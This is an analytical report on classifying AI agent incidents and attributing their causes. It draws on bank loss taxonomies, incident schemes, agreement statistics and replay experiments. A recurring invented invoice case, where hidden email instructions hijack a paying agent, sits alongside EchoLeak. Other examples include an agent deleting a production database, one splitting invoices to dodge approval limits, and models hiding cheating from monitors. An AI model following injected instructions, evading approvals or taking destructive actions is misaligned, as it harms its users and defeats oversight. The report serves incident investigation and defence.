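The EBA decided against a separate field for causes, arguing that the types, categories and flags already give enough detail to identify the main ones. The flags help somewhat, since the EBA intends them to pick out events with common characteristics or causes. But no flag would record that the payment tool had no limit or that an operator had left a login active. Those facts would appear only in a written description, which is much harder to search. ORX's separate taxonomy of causes looks better for incidents in which several things went wrong.

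### What the banks objected to

The EBA received nineteen responses to its consultation and held a workshop with the industry in November 2024. Many of the banks' objections were about whether two people would classify the same loss in the same way, although banks also had an interest in less work.

Several comments concerned overlapping categories. Respondents couldn't distinguish mistreatment of a client from poor service after a sale, or either from negligent loss of a client's assets. They also asked how to separate anti-competitive conduct from improper market practices, since traders who manipulate a benchmark may be doing both. The EBA merged some of these categories and rewrote others.

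Other objections were about the draft's flags for large losses and for pending losses, which a bank has not yet confirmed. These flags could become outdated, because a loss can grow until it counts as large and a pending loss may disappear within weeks. The EBA removed both flags, partly because a taxonomy should be stable.

The draft also contained five flags for environmental, social and governance risks. Banks said they could not tell whether climate change had caused a particular flood or storm. The EBA kept one general flag and a separate one for greenwashing, meaning misleading claims about sustainability. It told banks to apply the general flag to all losses from extreme weather, whether or not climate change was responsible. A flood is easy to observe, and analysts can study the role of climate change later using data on how often floods occur and how much they cost.

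The same approach would suit AI agents. The person who fills in a record can usually find out whether an agent was involved in an event, but may not be able to tell whether the agent caused it. A flag for involvement would be easier to apply consistently than one for causation, and investigators could still use it to find the cases they need.

Banks also complained that they could not automate many of the flags and would have to check events by hand. This objection is harder to address, because a flag that a computer could derive from the event type would add no information.

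### The Commission's amendments

The EBA sent its draft to the European Commission in August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission announced it would adopt the rules with changes, and the EBA replied with a formal opinion in April. By then, the two largely agreed on the taxonomy. The EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on European Commission’s amendments* (2026) objects to two changes, both to the business indicator, the measure of a bank's size that determines its capital requirement. One would let banks combine two ways of calculating part of the indicator, and the other would require them to notify supervisors only of material changes in how they do so.

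The EBA welcomed the Commission's clearer descriptions of the categories and flags, and its fixed dates for reclassifying old losses. The Commission kept both disputed changes when it adopted the rules in May. The rules came into force on 23 September 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026).

### One exclusive event type and several flags

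The system that came out of this process gives each loss exactly one event type and as many flags as apply. Three invented losses show why the two need different rules:

| Loss | Event type | Flags, apart from business line |
|---|---|---|
| €60,000 stolen through a supplier's AI agent | External fraud | Cyber, third party |
| €40,000 lost when a model provider's servers fail | System failure | Other technology risk, third party |
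| €25,000 lost when a clerk mistypes a payment | Execution failure | None |

Adding up the losses by event type gives the correct total, €125,000. Adding them up by flag gives €200,000, because two of the losses are counted twice and the clerk's mistake is left out. But the third-party flag shows that €100,000 was lost in events that involved suppliers, which the event types can't show.

A flag works only if people remember to use it. Every record must have an event type, so a blank is an obvious mistake, but a missing flag could mean either that the flag does not apply or that nobody checked. An AI flag would be especially prone to this problem, because a firm may not know that one of its suppliers uses an agent. The flag should therefore allow three answers: yes, no and unknown.

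Experts quoted in WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* expect the extra flags to help banks track risks that cut across categories, including AI. However, none of the 15 official flags is for AI. A bank could add its own AI flag, but its figures would be comparable with another bank's only if both defined the flag the same way.

### The cost of changing the list

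When a list of loss categories changes, someone has to map the old records to the new list. The Commission requires banks to classify losses back to 1 January 2016 under the seven main types. Banks may choose whether to apply the Level 2 categories and flags back to the start of 2025. The EBA originally asked about three years of history for these, but conceded that this would be too burdensome. Banks will therefore have about ten years of comparable figures on external fraud, but perhaps less than two on model losses or suppliers.

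Even the main types may not be entirely comparable over time, although the EBA and the Commission treat them as unchanged and the types have the same names as in the Basel list. A bank following the Basel definition in 2018 could have recorded a deliberate breach of company policy as internal fraud. Under the new definition, the same event might belong under another type.

The subcategories are harder to convert. The EBA published a table that matches its categories to the Basel ones, and several EBA categories correspond to the same Basel subcategory. Basel's "Transaction capture, execution and maintenance", for example, matches the EBA's "data management" and "model implementation and use", among others. A new record of a misused model is therefore easy to convert to the old system, but to convert an old record, someone has to read it to find out whether it describes a misused model, bad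 data or a typing mistake. Old supplier losses are also hard to convert, because a record that identifies only a vendor as the cause does not show which new category applies.

The EBA judged the cost of the taxonomy negligible in its impact assessment, but accepted in its reply to the banks that the transition may be costly for a time. Banks expected extensive manual work, especially after a merger, when one bank has to convert another's records. ORX has published mappings in both directions between its taxonomy and the EBA's. ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025) reports that firms using ORX's event list in full can "substantially derive" the EBA's categories. This should save those firms a lot of work, but "substantially" suggests that a person will still have to decide some cases.

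Reporting to supervisors will take longer to change. The accounting firm BDO's *EBA Simplification Package* describes proposals under which banks would keep using the old forms until late 2027, filling in only the seven main types. They would then report each loss above a certain size separately, including those since the new taxonomy took effect, and submit a ten-year history once. In July 2026 the German Banking Industry Committee objected that the proposals would not really simplify reporting and that parts of them departed from the taxonomy. It wanted the EBA to reconsider some of the fields, including one for pending losses, which the EBA had removed from its flags a year earlier.

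The EBA is consulting until 31 December on further rules that would let smaller banks use a less detailed taxonomy, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on RTS on operational risk management framework*. This would spare them some work but make their records less useful to anyone looking for a narrow category such as model losses.

Lists of AI incident categories will probably change more often than the Basel list has, because the technology is changing faster. The easiest way to keep old records usable is to store facts as well as labels. If the record of the invoice case includes the email, the model version, the payment tool's permissions and the state of the login, an analyst can reclassify it under any later list. A record containing only the words "external fraud" would not show that an AI agent was involved.

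## Classification schemes for AI agent incidents, and how consistently they are applied

AI incidents have no official classification list like the one EU banks now use for their losses. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Some schemes classify incidents by why a system failed, and others by what harm followed, where people lost control of an agent, or which safeguard should have worked. An incident can therefore have a label under every scheme without contradiction. It is a bigger problem if two people label the same incident differently under the same scheme, and the few studies that measured this had mixed results.

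### Why the system failed

The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme records what a system was for (such as face recognition), the technology behind it (such as a transformer, the kind of network in most language models) and the technical cause of its failure (such as a bias in its data). The person applying the scheme marks each label "known" or "potential". In the invoice case, an editor who has seen the email can record the hidden instructions as a known cause, while one who has only a news story about missing money can record them as a potential cause at most. These markings show which labels are uncertain, but anyone who counts causes must decide whether to include the potential ones.

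The MIT causal scheme has three fields: whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) called these factors coarse-grained and used them as a starting point for a longer list of 14 failure modes, including hallucination, malicious use and failure of safety guardrails. They labeled each of 499 incidents with every failure mode that applied, and separately recorded the harm and who suffered it.

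Computer security has more detailed lists of agent risks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of ten in December 2025. Kumar and colleagues applied it to their registry and set the minimum evidence for each risk. "Agent goal hijack", for example, requires evidence that an attacker's content redirected the agent, while "tool misuse" requires evidence that the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely but within its permissions. Of the 451 records that the list could cover, 350 received more than one label. This suggests that agent incidents usually involve several mechanisms, though the totals partly reflect how Kumar and colleagues wrote their labelling rules, because 175 records were labelled by rules alone.

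Microsoft's security testers published their own list of failure modes in April 2025, based largely on interviews and on attacks they thought likely. They then spent a year attacking deployed agents. In June 2026 Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories:

- compromised plug-ins and other outside components;
- goal hijacking;
- agents that gain power by making false claims to other agents;
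- visual tricks against agents that operate a computer screen;
- misleading material that an attacker plants early in a session;
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools;
- disclosure of how the agent works.

These additions rest on better evidence than the first version did, but that evidence comes from people who were trying to break in. None of the seven fits an agent that misreads an account number with no attacker present. Only 92 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry involve no adversary, but they include 87 of the 184 records with actual harm.

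OWASP and Microsoft also use the term "goal hijacking" differently. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule for OWASP's version, any attacker's content that redirects the agent's decisions qualifies. Microsoft reserves the term for instructions that seem to fit the agent's task but quietly replace its final goal. Merging two sets of records by category name would therefore combine different kinds of incidents.

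### What harm followed

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University classifies incidents by harm. Its framework requires an observable injury, loss or damage for harm to be tangible. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, and has categories such as physical health, financial loss and human rights violations.

The firm in the invoice case suffered a tangible financial loss. If its agent had read the email but paid nothing, the harm would have been only potential. These labels are relatively easy to assign because nobody needs to know how the model works. However, the loss would get the same label if there had been no thief and the agent had misread an account number, so the labels give little guidance on what to fix.

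### Where the interaction with people broke down

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what people could know, see, stop or undo when an agent failed. The team searched AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, checked 950 candidates against the original news reports, and kept 695 incidents. Two authors described what went wrong in 200 of these and grouped similar descriptions. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, the team had 12 failure modes in three stages.

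| Stage | Failure modes, with the number of incidents |
|---|---|
| During the interaction | Unclear agent role (88), unclear provenance of information (224), limited visibility (38), insufficient control (81), boundary violation (261) |
| When something goes wrong | Failure goes undetected (152), no timely intervention (60), failed intervention or handoff (42), no effective repair (42) |
| Over time | Behavioural drift (56), overextension of delegated authority (44), unhealthy dependency (54) |

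An incident can have several modes, with an average of about 1.6. The authors also recorded the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part at each step, and high if the agent acted alone between points of human involvement. Every mode occurred at both levels, but 54 of the 60 cases of "no timely intervention" involved high autonomy. In one of them, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

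The study defines agents broadly. About 65% of the incidents involved low autonomy, and many of these were chatbot failures, such as ChatGPT inventing newspaper articles. The totals therefore reflect conversations more than actions such as making payments or deleting files. The study also appears to have missed about 230 eligible incidents, since 23 qualified in a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 records it had passed over. All 23 fitted the existing modes, so the list of modes looks more complete than the collection of incidents.

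### Which safeguard should have worked

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) classifies a failure by the layer of control that should have stopped it. The four layers are controls on a single agent, controls on how agents affect one another, human supervision, and operations such as monitoring and rollback. If several layers failed, the primary one is the earliest that would have interrupted the failure if it had worked properly.

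This rule assigns 52 of their 62 incidents (84%) to the single-agent layer and only two to human supervision. But 51 incidents involved more than one layer, and weak supervision contributed to 69% of all incidents, so the primary labels alone could make supervision seem unimportant. The authors had expected more primary failures in supervision and in the interaction between agents, and they accept that their rule pushes incidents towards the first layer.

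The invoice case could plausibly have these labels:

| Scheme | Labels for the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Paying invoices; language model; obeying instructions in a stranger's text |
| MIT causal scheme | Human, intentional, after deployment (the thief), or AI, unintentional, after deployment (the agent) |
| OWASP | Agent goal hijack, tool misuse, and perhaps identity and privilege abuse |
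| Microsoft | Prompt injection, and goal hijacking if the instructions looked like part of the task |
| CSET | Tangible financial loss that has occurred |
| Wang and colleagues | Boundary violation, failure goes undetected, and perhaps overextension of delegated authority |
| Telukunta and colleagues | Single agent as the primary layer, with supervision and operations as secondary layers |

The label "failure goes undetected" fits if staff found the payments later. If someone watched the money leave but could not stop it, "no timely intervention" would fit better. A newspaper report may not include this detail.

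### The bank structure applied to agents

Banks assign each incident a single event type, but none of these schemes does. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) proposes doing so for AI agents and, like banks, separates cause, event and impact. An incident may have several causes, taken mainly from OWASP's list, and the record should include every material impact, but each incident has only one primary event. Prompt injection is therefore a cause, and the event is what the agent did as a result, such as making an unauthorised payment. Politano argues that this also clarifies responsibility, because engineers can own the causes while the business that uses the agent owns the events.

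Two pairs of events are easy to confuse, so Politano gives a rule for each:

- If an attacker's input redirected the agent, the event is "unauthorized execution". If the agent exceeded its limits without outside manipulation, the event is an "autonomous policy violation".
- If data left the organisation's trust boundary, the event is "data exfiltration". If it reached an unauthorised person inside, the event is "data leakage".

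These rules classify the invoice case as unauthorised execution. But in one of Politano's worked examples, a user exploits weak identity checks to obtain a large refund from an agent, and Politano calls the event "external fraud". The invoice case also involves an outsider who tricked an agent into paying, so it fits both labels, and neither rule helps to choose between them. The two cases arguably differ in cause, since the invoice thief changed the agent's instructions while the refund customer only exploited a weak check, but the structure is meant to keep causes out of the event.

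The rule for unauthorised execution requires an attacker, so it already depends on a cause. If the firm never found the hidden text, it would probably record a policy violation instead. For the invoice case, "external fraud" seems better because it matches the banks' list, and a flag could show that someone had redirected an agent.

The category "autonomous policy violation" is a useful addition, though. It covers the agent that split an invoice to avoid an approval limit, and reviewers can apply it without deciding what the agent intended.

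### How researchers measure agreement

To test whether people apply a scheme consistently, researchers ask two people to label the same incidents independently. The share of matching labels can be misleading, because some labels will match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches, and p_e is the share expected if both people assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

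Suppose two people decide whether poor supervision contributed to each of 100 incidents. Each answers yes 50 times, and they agree on 80 incidents. By chance, both would say yes to 25 incidents and no to another 25, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 50%. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

The correction for chance matters most for rare labels. If each person had answered yes for only 10 of 100 incidents, which is about how rare many failure modes are, they would agree on 82% of incidents by chance. Agreement on 80% would then give a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance, and they would not have agreed on a single yes.

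Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can handle missing labels. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only if alpha is above 0.80, and tentative ones if it is between 0.67 and 0.80.

### What the agreement studies found

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies 1,331 AI incidents involving children and uses alpha as its main measure. The table lists its results alongside those of the other studies.

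| Study | Who assigned the labels | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two of the authors | 139 incidents | Kappa of 0.74 to 0.93 for the 12 failure modes, 0.95 for autonomy |
| Telukunta and colleagues | One AI model with two differently worded prompts | 363 screened items | Kappa of 0.83 |
| Telukunta and colleagues | AI models from two companies, with the same prompt | 363 screened items | Kappa of 0.64 |
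| Jiao and colleagues | Two members of the research team | 150 incidents | Alpha of 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes |
| Kumar and colleagues | A curator, then a reviewer who could see the curator's labels | 487 records | No figure |

Wang and colleagues have the best results, but the two people who assigned the labels had also helped to write the definitions. People who had only the codebook would probably agree less. The figures for individual modes are also imprecise because some modes are rare. Behavioural drift has the lowest kappa, 0.74. If it was as common in the sample as in the full collection, it occurred in only about 11 of the 139 incidents, so one or two different decisions could have changed its kappa noticeably.

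The figures from Telukunta and colleagues are hard to compare with the others. AI models extracted facts from each source and fixed rules turned those facts into a layer; the people who built the scheme did not label the incidents twice themselves. Most of the 363 items did not qualify for the study, so the kappas largely measure agreement about which items to include. The two companies' models disagreed on only 32 items (9%), but kappa was 0.64 because chance would produce many matches when most items are irrelevant. After the first author reviewed these disagreements, the collection grew from 50 incidents to 62.

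Jiao and colleagues found that agreement on failure modes was barely high enough for tentative conclusions, and they call all findings that depend on those labels provisional. The two coders often disagreed about whether a failure violated the norms of its setting or broke governance rules. Both labels fall under human, organisational and deployment failures, which account for 779 incidents, compared with 196 for failures of the model itself. Confusing the two labels would therefore change the ranking within that group but not its total.

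Kumar and colleagues could not calculate agreement because their second reviewer saw the first reviewer's labels. A reviewer who sees earlier labels can catch mistakes but may also accept doubtful ones. They instead tested how much the doubtful labels could affect one result. They had marked 113 records as debatable on whether the agent itself had acted. Among the records in which they judged that it had, 33% involved actual harm. Reassigning the debatable records to make this share as low or as high as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%. Readers can use this range, unlike kappa, to judge how far to trust the 33% figure, but the test does not check whether the undisputed labels are right.

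### Why people disagree about labels

**Public evidence is limited.** For 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, the sources do not show whether a safeguard worked. Every record lists the agent's access to tools as unknown. A public record of the invoice case would probably omit the unlimited payment tool and the open login, although the firm would need to know about both to prevent another theft.

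Some researchers fill such gaps by assuming the worst. Li and colleagues describe a chatbot that persuaded someone to have their dog put down. They could not tell whether this was the wrong decision, so they assumed it was. Jiao and colleagues similarly used a flag for possible worst cases, and its kappa was 0.58, the lowest in their study. One reason may be that two people can imagine different outcomes from the same article.

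When evidence about an incident is limited, agreement between readers can also be a poor sign that their label is correct. If a newspaper wrongly reports that an agent ignored an instruction, two careful readers will probably choose the same wrong label.

Jiao and colleagues found agreement lowest where the boundaries between categories are disputed. Their coders had trouble with norms and governance, and with separating improper use from malicious use, which depends on someone's intent. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by avoiding judgements about mental states, writing criteria to distinguish similar modes, and splitting or merging categories when incidents fell between them. These steps probably explain part of their better result.

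**Some schemes allow only one cause per incident.** Li and colleagues recorded every failure mode that applied, but Jiao and colleagues, who built on their work, recorded only the one most directly connected to the harm. In the invoice case, that would probably be malicious use, and the record would omit the payment tool and the login. This rule may also have lowered agreement, because two people could identify the same three failures and still disagree about which was most directly connected to the harm.

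The comparison with Wang and colleagues seems to support this, since they allowed several labels and had higher agreement. But they studied different incidents, used a different measure, and had coders make a separate yes-or-no decision for each mode. Telukunta and colleagues provide evidence in the other direction. When the two companies' models could add secondary layers freely, on average only about 17% of the secondary layers that either model assigned to an incident were assigned by both. The first author settled the disagreements, so the finding that 82% of incidents involved several layers depends heavily on one person's judgement.

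Allowing several labels per incident therefore preserves information but does not guarantee consistency. Multiple labels seem to work better when people must answer yes or no for every category than when they add whichever labels occur to them. A proper test would have the same people label the same incidents under both rules, which none of these studies did.

### One shared scheme or several

The main argument for a single scheme is that people could combine records from different organisations and compare one year with another. Sidhu and colleagues warn that without a standard classification, it may be hard to compare how companies sort and prioritise their incidents. Using several schemes also takes more work, and the AI Incident Database has yet to complete even one. AI models could do much of the labelling, but results from Telukunta and colleagues suggest that changing the model could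 change the totals.

Sidhu and colleagues nevertheless see less need to unify classification schemes than legal definitions. A definition can determine whether a company must report an incident, so conflicting definitions cause problems. Classification schemes can coexist because they address different aspects of an incident. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

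A single scheme may also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a list of AI methods written before transformers would now put most incidents under "other". Microsoft had to add seven categories to its scheme after little more than a year. Each revision of a shared list would create the same conversion problems that banks face when their list changes.

The best compromise is probably to standardise a short list of event types and a few basic facts, and let researchers keep several schemes for classifying causes. Wang and colleagues suggest recording some useful facts that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database do not: the agent's autonomy, how many actions it had taken since a person was last involved, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the consequences.

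Facts of this kind may be easier to record consistently than causes. Autonomy had the highest kappa in the study by Wang and colleagues, 0.95, even though they relied on public reports. But they used only two levels, so an agent whose user approved its plan in advance and one whose user saw only a summary afterwards both count as highly autonomous. In the invoice case, that difference might decide whether anyone could have stopped the payments. A company with its own logs could use finer levels, but it should first check that people who did not write the definitions can apply them consistently.

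## Tracing a failure through the model, the prompt, the tools and the people

Attribution is the work of determining which causes were present in a particular incident and how much each contributed. A classification scheme only provides names for those causes. In the invoice case, an investigator would want to know why the model followed instructions in a stranger's email, and whether the thief would still have got the money if the operator had logged out. These two questions require different evidence, which different companies hold.

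### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues adapted their framework from methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation. They treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes and look for three kinds:

- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: the training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
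- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool with too much access, or a web page with false or hostile content.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent handled its input. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly.

Cognitive errors lie closest to the harm, and the other factors help produce them. The term describes behaviour that an investigator can observe, without implying that an agent thinks like a person, and it helps narrow down what to fix. Suppose a coding agent is adding card payments to a website. Showing it more of the files may solve the problem if it overlooks existing code and writes a duplicate, but won't help if it has already seen all the files and doesn't take into account that subscriptions renew.

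System factors can be hard to identify, even for the developer. After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

The framework produces hypotheses, and each one needs its own evidence. For the invoice case they might look like this:

| Possible cause | Kind | Evidence that would test it |
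|---|---|---|
| Training had not taught the model to ignore orders in emails | System | Training documents, change logs, access to the same model version |
| The scaffolding let hidden text through | System | A log of what entered and left each component |
| The email contained instructions | Contextual | The full text that the model received, including the hidden part |
| The payment tool had no limit, and a login was active | Contextual | The permissions and state of the tools at the time |
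| The agent mistook the text for a genuine order, or followed it despite signs that it was not | Cognitive | The agent's written reasoning, responses and actions |

Some causes fit two kinds. The missing payment limit is contextual if the deployer set up the tool, but it looks more like a system factor if the developer shipped the agent that way. Ezell and colleagues advise using whichever label is most useful for finding a fix.

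The framework is weaker on people. Aviation investigators use a scheme with separate levels for poor supervision and for the organisation. Ezell and colleagues cite that scheme but have no equivalent levels, so the operator's active login appears only as a tool with too much access. An investigator following the framework closely might never ask why the firm let an agent pay invoices without review. Sidhu and colleagues list records that would help answer such questions, including documented safeguards, design decisions, and staff procedures for approving actions and escalating problems.

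Ezell and colleagues also say that an incident report should give the exact model and system versions, basic facts about the tools, and a log with the sensitive parts removed. They say companies should keep the complete logs, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident, in case an investigator asks for them. The state of a tool is easy to lose. A log of the invoice agent's actions would show three payments, but it might not show that the operator had logged in the day before and never logged out.

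### What outsiders know about EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to EchoLeak, the June 2025 email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Public information supports a partial diagnosis. The scaffolding didn't catch the hostile email or stop the data from leaving. The email sat in an inbox that Copilot could read. The model then either failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or recognized the difference and complied anyway.

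Outsiders can't tell whether the model mistook outside text for its instructions or distinguished the two and followed the outside text anyway. The remedy depends on which happened. If the model confused them, marking outside text more clearly might be enough. If it didn't, clearer marking would probably do little, and the developer would have to train the model to refuse instructions in outside text.

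The design of Copilot's filters is not public either, and nobody has clearly described which emails would have got past them. Microsoft fixed the exploit after researchers reported it. But without the logs, the design of the defences and a record of what changed, outsiders cannot judge whether the fix stops this whole class of attack or only the emails the researchers tried.

An agent's written reasoning can suggest answers to such questions but cannot confirm them. If the invoice agent had written "the supplier has new bank details, so I will pay the new account", the obvious reading would be that it mistook the hidden text for news from the supplier. But Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its action. Training can make this worse, because developers who penalise a model for writing about cheating may teach it to hide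 the cheating. To confirm a hypothesis, investigators have to change something and run the agent again.

### Replay

In a replay, investigators restore the agent and its surroundings to a point before the harm, change one part, and let the agent continue. For the invoice case, they would use a copy of the payment system so that no money moves. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so they run the replay many times with and without the change and compare how often the harm recurs.

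Suppose they do 100 runs for each of five set-ups, with these invented results:

| Change | Runs in which the agent pays the thief |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Delete the hidden instructions | 0 |
| Limit the payment tool | 78 |
| End the operator's login | 81 |
| Limit the payment tool and end the login | 0 |

The hidden instructions clearly mattered. Testing the two routes one at a time would suggest that neither route mattered, since chance could explain why 78 and 81 differ from 80. Only the last row shows that the firm could have prevented the theft. Investigators who test single changes will miss causes that can substitute for each other, but testing combinations takes a lot of work, since ten suspected causes make 45 pairs.

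Investigators also need enough runs to distinguish a real effect from chance. If the harm recurs in four of five unchanged runs and two of five altered ones, the change may have done nothing, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. Rare failures require far more runs. If the agent obeys the email in an average of one run in 50, investigators would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen once or more.

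#### Rerunning without a change

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a test that shows why the unchanged runs are necessary. They simulated the back office of an online shop and collected 62 tasks at which small agents failed repeatedly. They gave the record of each failure to 13 stronger models and asked each model to name one step and a replacement for the action taken there. Software restored the exact state before that step and checked that every earlier observation matched the original. The agent continued five times from the replacement and five times from its original action, and the score was the difference between the two success rates.

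As a control, Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action. Even though nothing had changed, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, and without this control a useless diagnosis would have received credit for those successes. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. The differences between the 13 models were too uncertain to rank them, and there were five failures that none of the models could repair.

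A successful repair does not necessarily identify the original cause. In one task, the agent sent a customer an inadequate email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, which raised the success rate by 60 to 80 points. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised the rate by 60 points. Someone could have prevented the failure at either step, and replay cannot show that one of them is the real cause. This hardly matters for preventing a repeat, but it matters a lot if the two steps belong to different companies.

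#### Changing what the agent saw

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should back the claim with reruns, or with a method that reruns have validated. A person who only reads the transcript cannot tell a cause from something that happened to accompany the failure. They describe four kinds of change, each of which would suit the invoice case:

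- Repair the history, by deleting the hidden text from the email.
- Keep the words but change their apparent source, so that they seem to come from the operator.
- Substitute a placebo, meaning harmless text of the same length.
- Add the suspected cause where it was absent, by hiding the instructions in an invoice that the agent had handled correctly.

Changing the apparent source of the order would help answer the question that EchoLeak leaves open. If the agent pays equally often whether the order seems to come from the operator or from an email, the sender probably doesn't affect its decision. The source had a large effect in an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, where moving identical false claims between a model's own reasoning and other sources changed how often models corrected them, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

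Investigators would also do better to restore the run to a point before the first payment and then delete the email. If they restore it to just after that payment, the agent finds a €30,000 transfer with no reason for it, a situation that never arose in the real case.

Restoring the original conditions is difficult because a saved state can leave out something that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a model, so that only random tool failures could make the runs differ. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. When the researchers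 saved that position too, the differences disappeared.

Investigators should therefore compare a restored copy with the original run, since several copies can agree and all be wrong. They should also compare the individual steps, because the final result in this experiment was the same every time and a check of outcomes alone would have missed the small differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change what a real model does.

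### Sharing out causation in the invoice case

Replay can establish which combinations of factors produce the harm, but not how much of the harm to attribute to each factor. In simplified form, the theft required the hidden instructions and at least one of the two open routes, the payment tool or the login. Three common ways of assigning causation give different answers in this case.

Under **the but-for test**, a factor counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The instructions pass because there would have been no theft without them. Neither the payment limit problem nor the login passes, because the agent could still have used the other. The test therefore identifies only the instructions as a cause, even though closing both routes would have prevented the theft.

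**The degree of responsibility**, which the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed, gives partial credit to a factor that would have been decisive in slightly different circumstances. It is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor made the difference:

- The instructions already make the difference, so *k* is 0 and their degree is 1.
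- The payment tool would make the difference if the login were closed. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and its degree is 1/2.
- The login would make the difference if the payment tool had a limit, so its degree is also 1/2.

These degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of anything.

The **Shapley value**, from cooperative game theory, does give each factor a share of the credit for the theft. The calculation starts with no factors and adds them one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the factor that makes the theft possible gets the credit.

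| Order in which the factors are added | Factor that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| Instructions, payment tool, login | Payment tool |
| Instructions, login, payment tool | Login |
| Payment tool, instructions, login | Instructions |
| Payment tool, login, instructions | Instructions |
| Login, instructions, payment tool | Instructions |
| Login, payment tool, instructions | Instructions |

The instructions get the credit in four of the six orders, so their share is 2/3. Each route gets it in one, so its share is 1/6. The shares always add up to 1. If they were used to divide the €60,000, the instructions would account for €40,000 and each route for €10,000.

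That would be a mistake. The thief is unlikely to pay, and all three measures make each of the firm's failings look less serious because there were two. Suppose the operator had logged out, leaving the payment tool as the only route. The theft would then have needed both the instructions and the tool, so the tool would pass the but-for test, with a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. With the login active as well, the firm's combined Shapley share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and neither failing passes the but-for test.

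The Shapley value also depends on which factors the investigator lists. The model's tendency to obey text from strangers was just as necessary as the instructions, but the calculation above treated it as fixed. Adding it as a fourth factor gives the instructions and the tendency 5/12 each and the two routes 1/12 each. The developer's share rises from 0 to 5/12 and the firm's falls from 1/3 to 1/6, although the facts of the case have not changed. A developer and a deployer in a dispute would therefore each have reason to argue about which factors belong on the list.

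The calculations also treat the two routes as equal, regardless of which one was used. If the logs show that all three payments went through the payment tool, an investigator could reasonably conclude that the login did not contribute to this theft, though the firm should still close that route.

Fault and liability depend on facts that the formulas leave out, such as whether the firm had a duty to limit payments, whether the developer had warned customers about hidden instructions, what the contracts say, and what each party knew. The formulas are more useful for prevention. To apply them, investigators must state which combinations of factors were sufficient to cause the incident, and a degree of 1/2 indicates that closing one route will not be enough.

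### How well software can find the failing step

Replay needs a working copy of the agent and many runs, so researchers have built software that uses the log of a failed run to identify the decisive step and, if there were several agents, the one responsible. They usually define the decisive step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, which is a but-for test.

Much of this work uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. One part contains short runs, averaging 9 steps, and the other contains long runs, averaging 52. The first results for identifying the exact step were poor, with accuracies of 25.5% on the short runs and 8.8% on the long ones, as cited in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026).

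Results improved considerably in 2026, mainly because researchers organised the evidence better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model map which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. With this method, GLM-5.2 named the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%, compared with 17.9% for the exact step when it simply read the whole log. *FALAT* (2026) also searches along such dependencies, and reports finding the exact step in 46.0% of the short runs and 29.1% of the long ones.

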